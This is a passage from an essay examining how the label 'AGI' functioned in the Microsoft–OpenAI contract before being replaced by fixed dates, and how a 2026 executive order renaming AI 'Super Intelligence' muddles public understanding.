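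This left the decision to people with an interest in the result. Aguilera Briones compares such definitions to a safety standard written by the company that has to meet it. The standard may be sound, but outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check it.

In 2023 the companies reportedly added another trigger, a system able to generate profits of around $100 billion. This operationalisation is easier to check than a claim of general intelligence, but its construct validity is poor. A narrow program extremely good at selling advertisements might pass, while a system that could do any office job would fail if OpenAI gave it away.

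When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent, and the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. This dealt with the conflict of interest but left the meaning of "AGI" ambiguous. The experts would have had to choose among the rival definitions, so two honest panels could have reached opposite verdicts on the same model.

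In April 2026 the companies removed the trigger. Huxiu reports that Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and the revenue-sharing arrangement until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, he could tell them that the term no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft agreement.

The companies had in effect tabooed "AGI" by using a date instead, and this settled nearly everything their lawyers might have fought about, since no panel of experts is needed to interpret a date. But a date can't serve the clause's purpose. Microsoft will keep its licence for years after OpenAI builds an enormously powerful system if that happens in 2028, and the licence will end in 2032 even if nobody has built one.

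To use Yudkowsky's technique, the companies would have had to describe the kind of system that no single company should own. They might have named particular abilities, such as doing most office jobs without supervision, and agreed on how to test for them. That would have been harder to negotiate than a date, and they may have had good commercial reasons not to try. Huxiu does not speculate about their motives. The question of who should control such a system is still open, and the two companies no longer have a contractual reason to answer it.

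### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, an executive order directed US federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human being. Under the order, a fairly simple program that sorts an agency's letters could also be called "Super Intelligence" if it meets the legal definition of AI.

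Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the old name, "AI", is also a thick term, because calling software AI makes it sound sophisticated and perhaps even intelligent, whatever it does. The new name presumably strengthens that impression.

Officials can easily avoid the problem when they apply a law, because they can ignore the name and check whether a program meets the legal definition. Luccioni and LaCroix, however, point out that legal definitions of AI vary widely, from systems that infer outputs from inputs to automated decision-making tools in general, and they argue that policies on "AI" are bound to fail if the term doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies. That seems too strong. Bicycles and lorries have little in common, but a traffic law can cover both if it states which vehicles it applies to. Still, a rule written with chatbots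 in mind may be a poor fit for software that reads X-rays.

For everyone else, the order replaces one short label with another, which Yudkowsky warned against. Someone who reads that an agency now uses Super Intelligence for benefit claims learns nothing about how it will handle her own claim. She would learn more from a plain description, such as that a program checks each form for missing information and a clerk makes the decision. That description would not settle whether the government should use a name that makes its software sound more capable than it is. The name may also cause trouble for future lawmakers, because if Congress ever wants to regulate only machines that surpass people at nearly everything, the obvious word for them will already be the official name for all AI.
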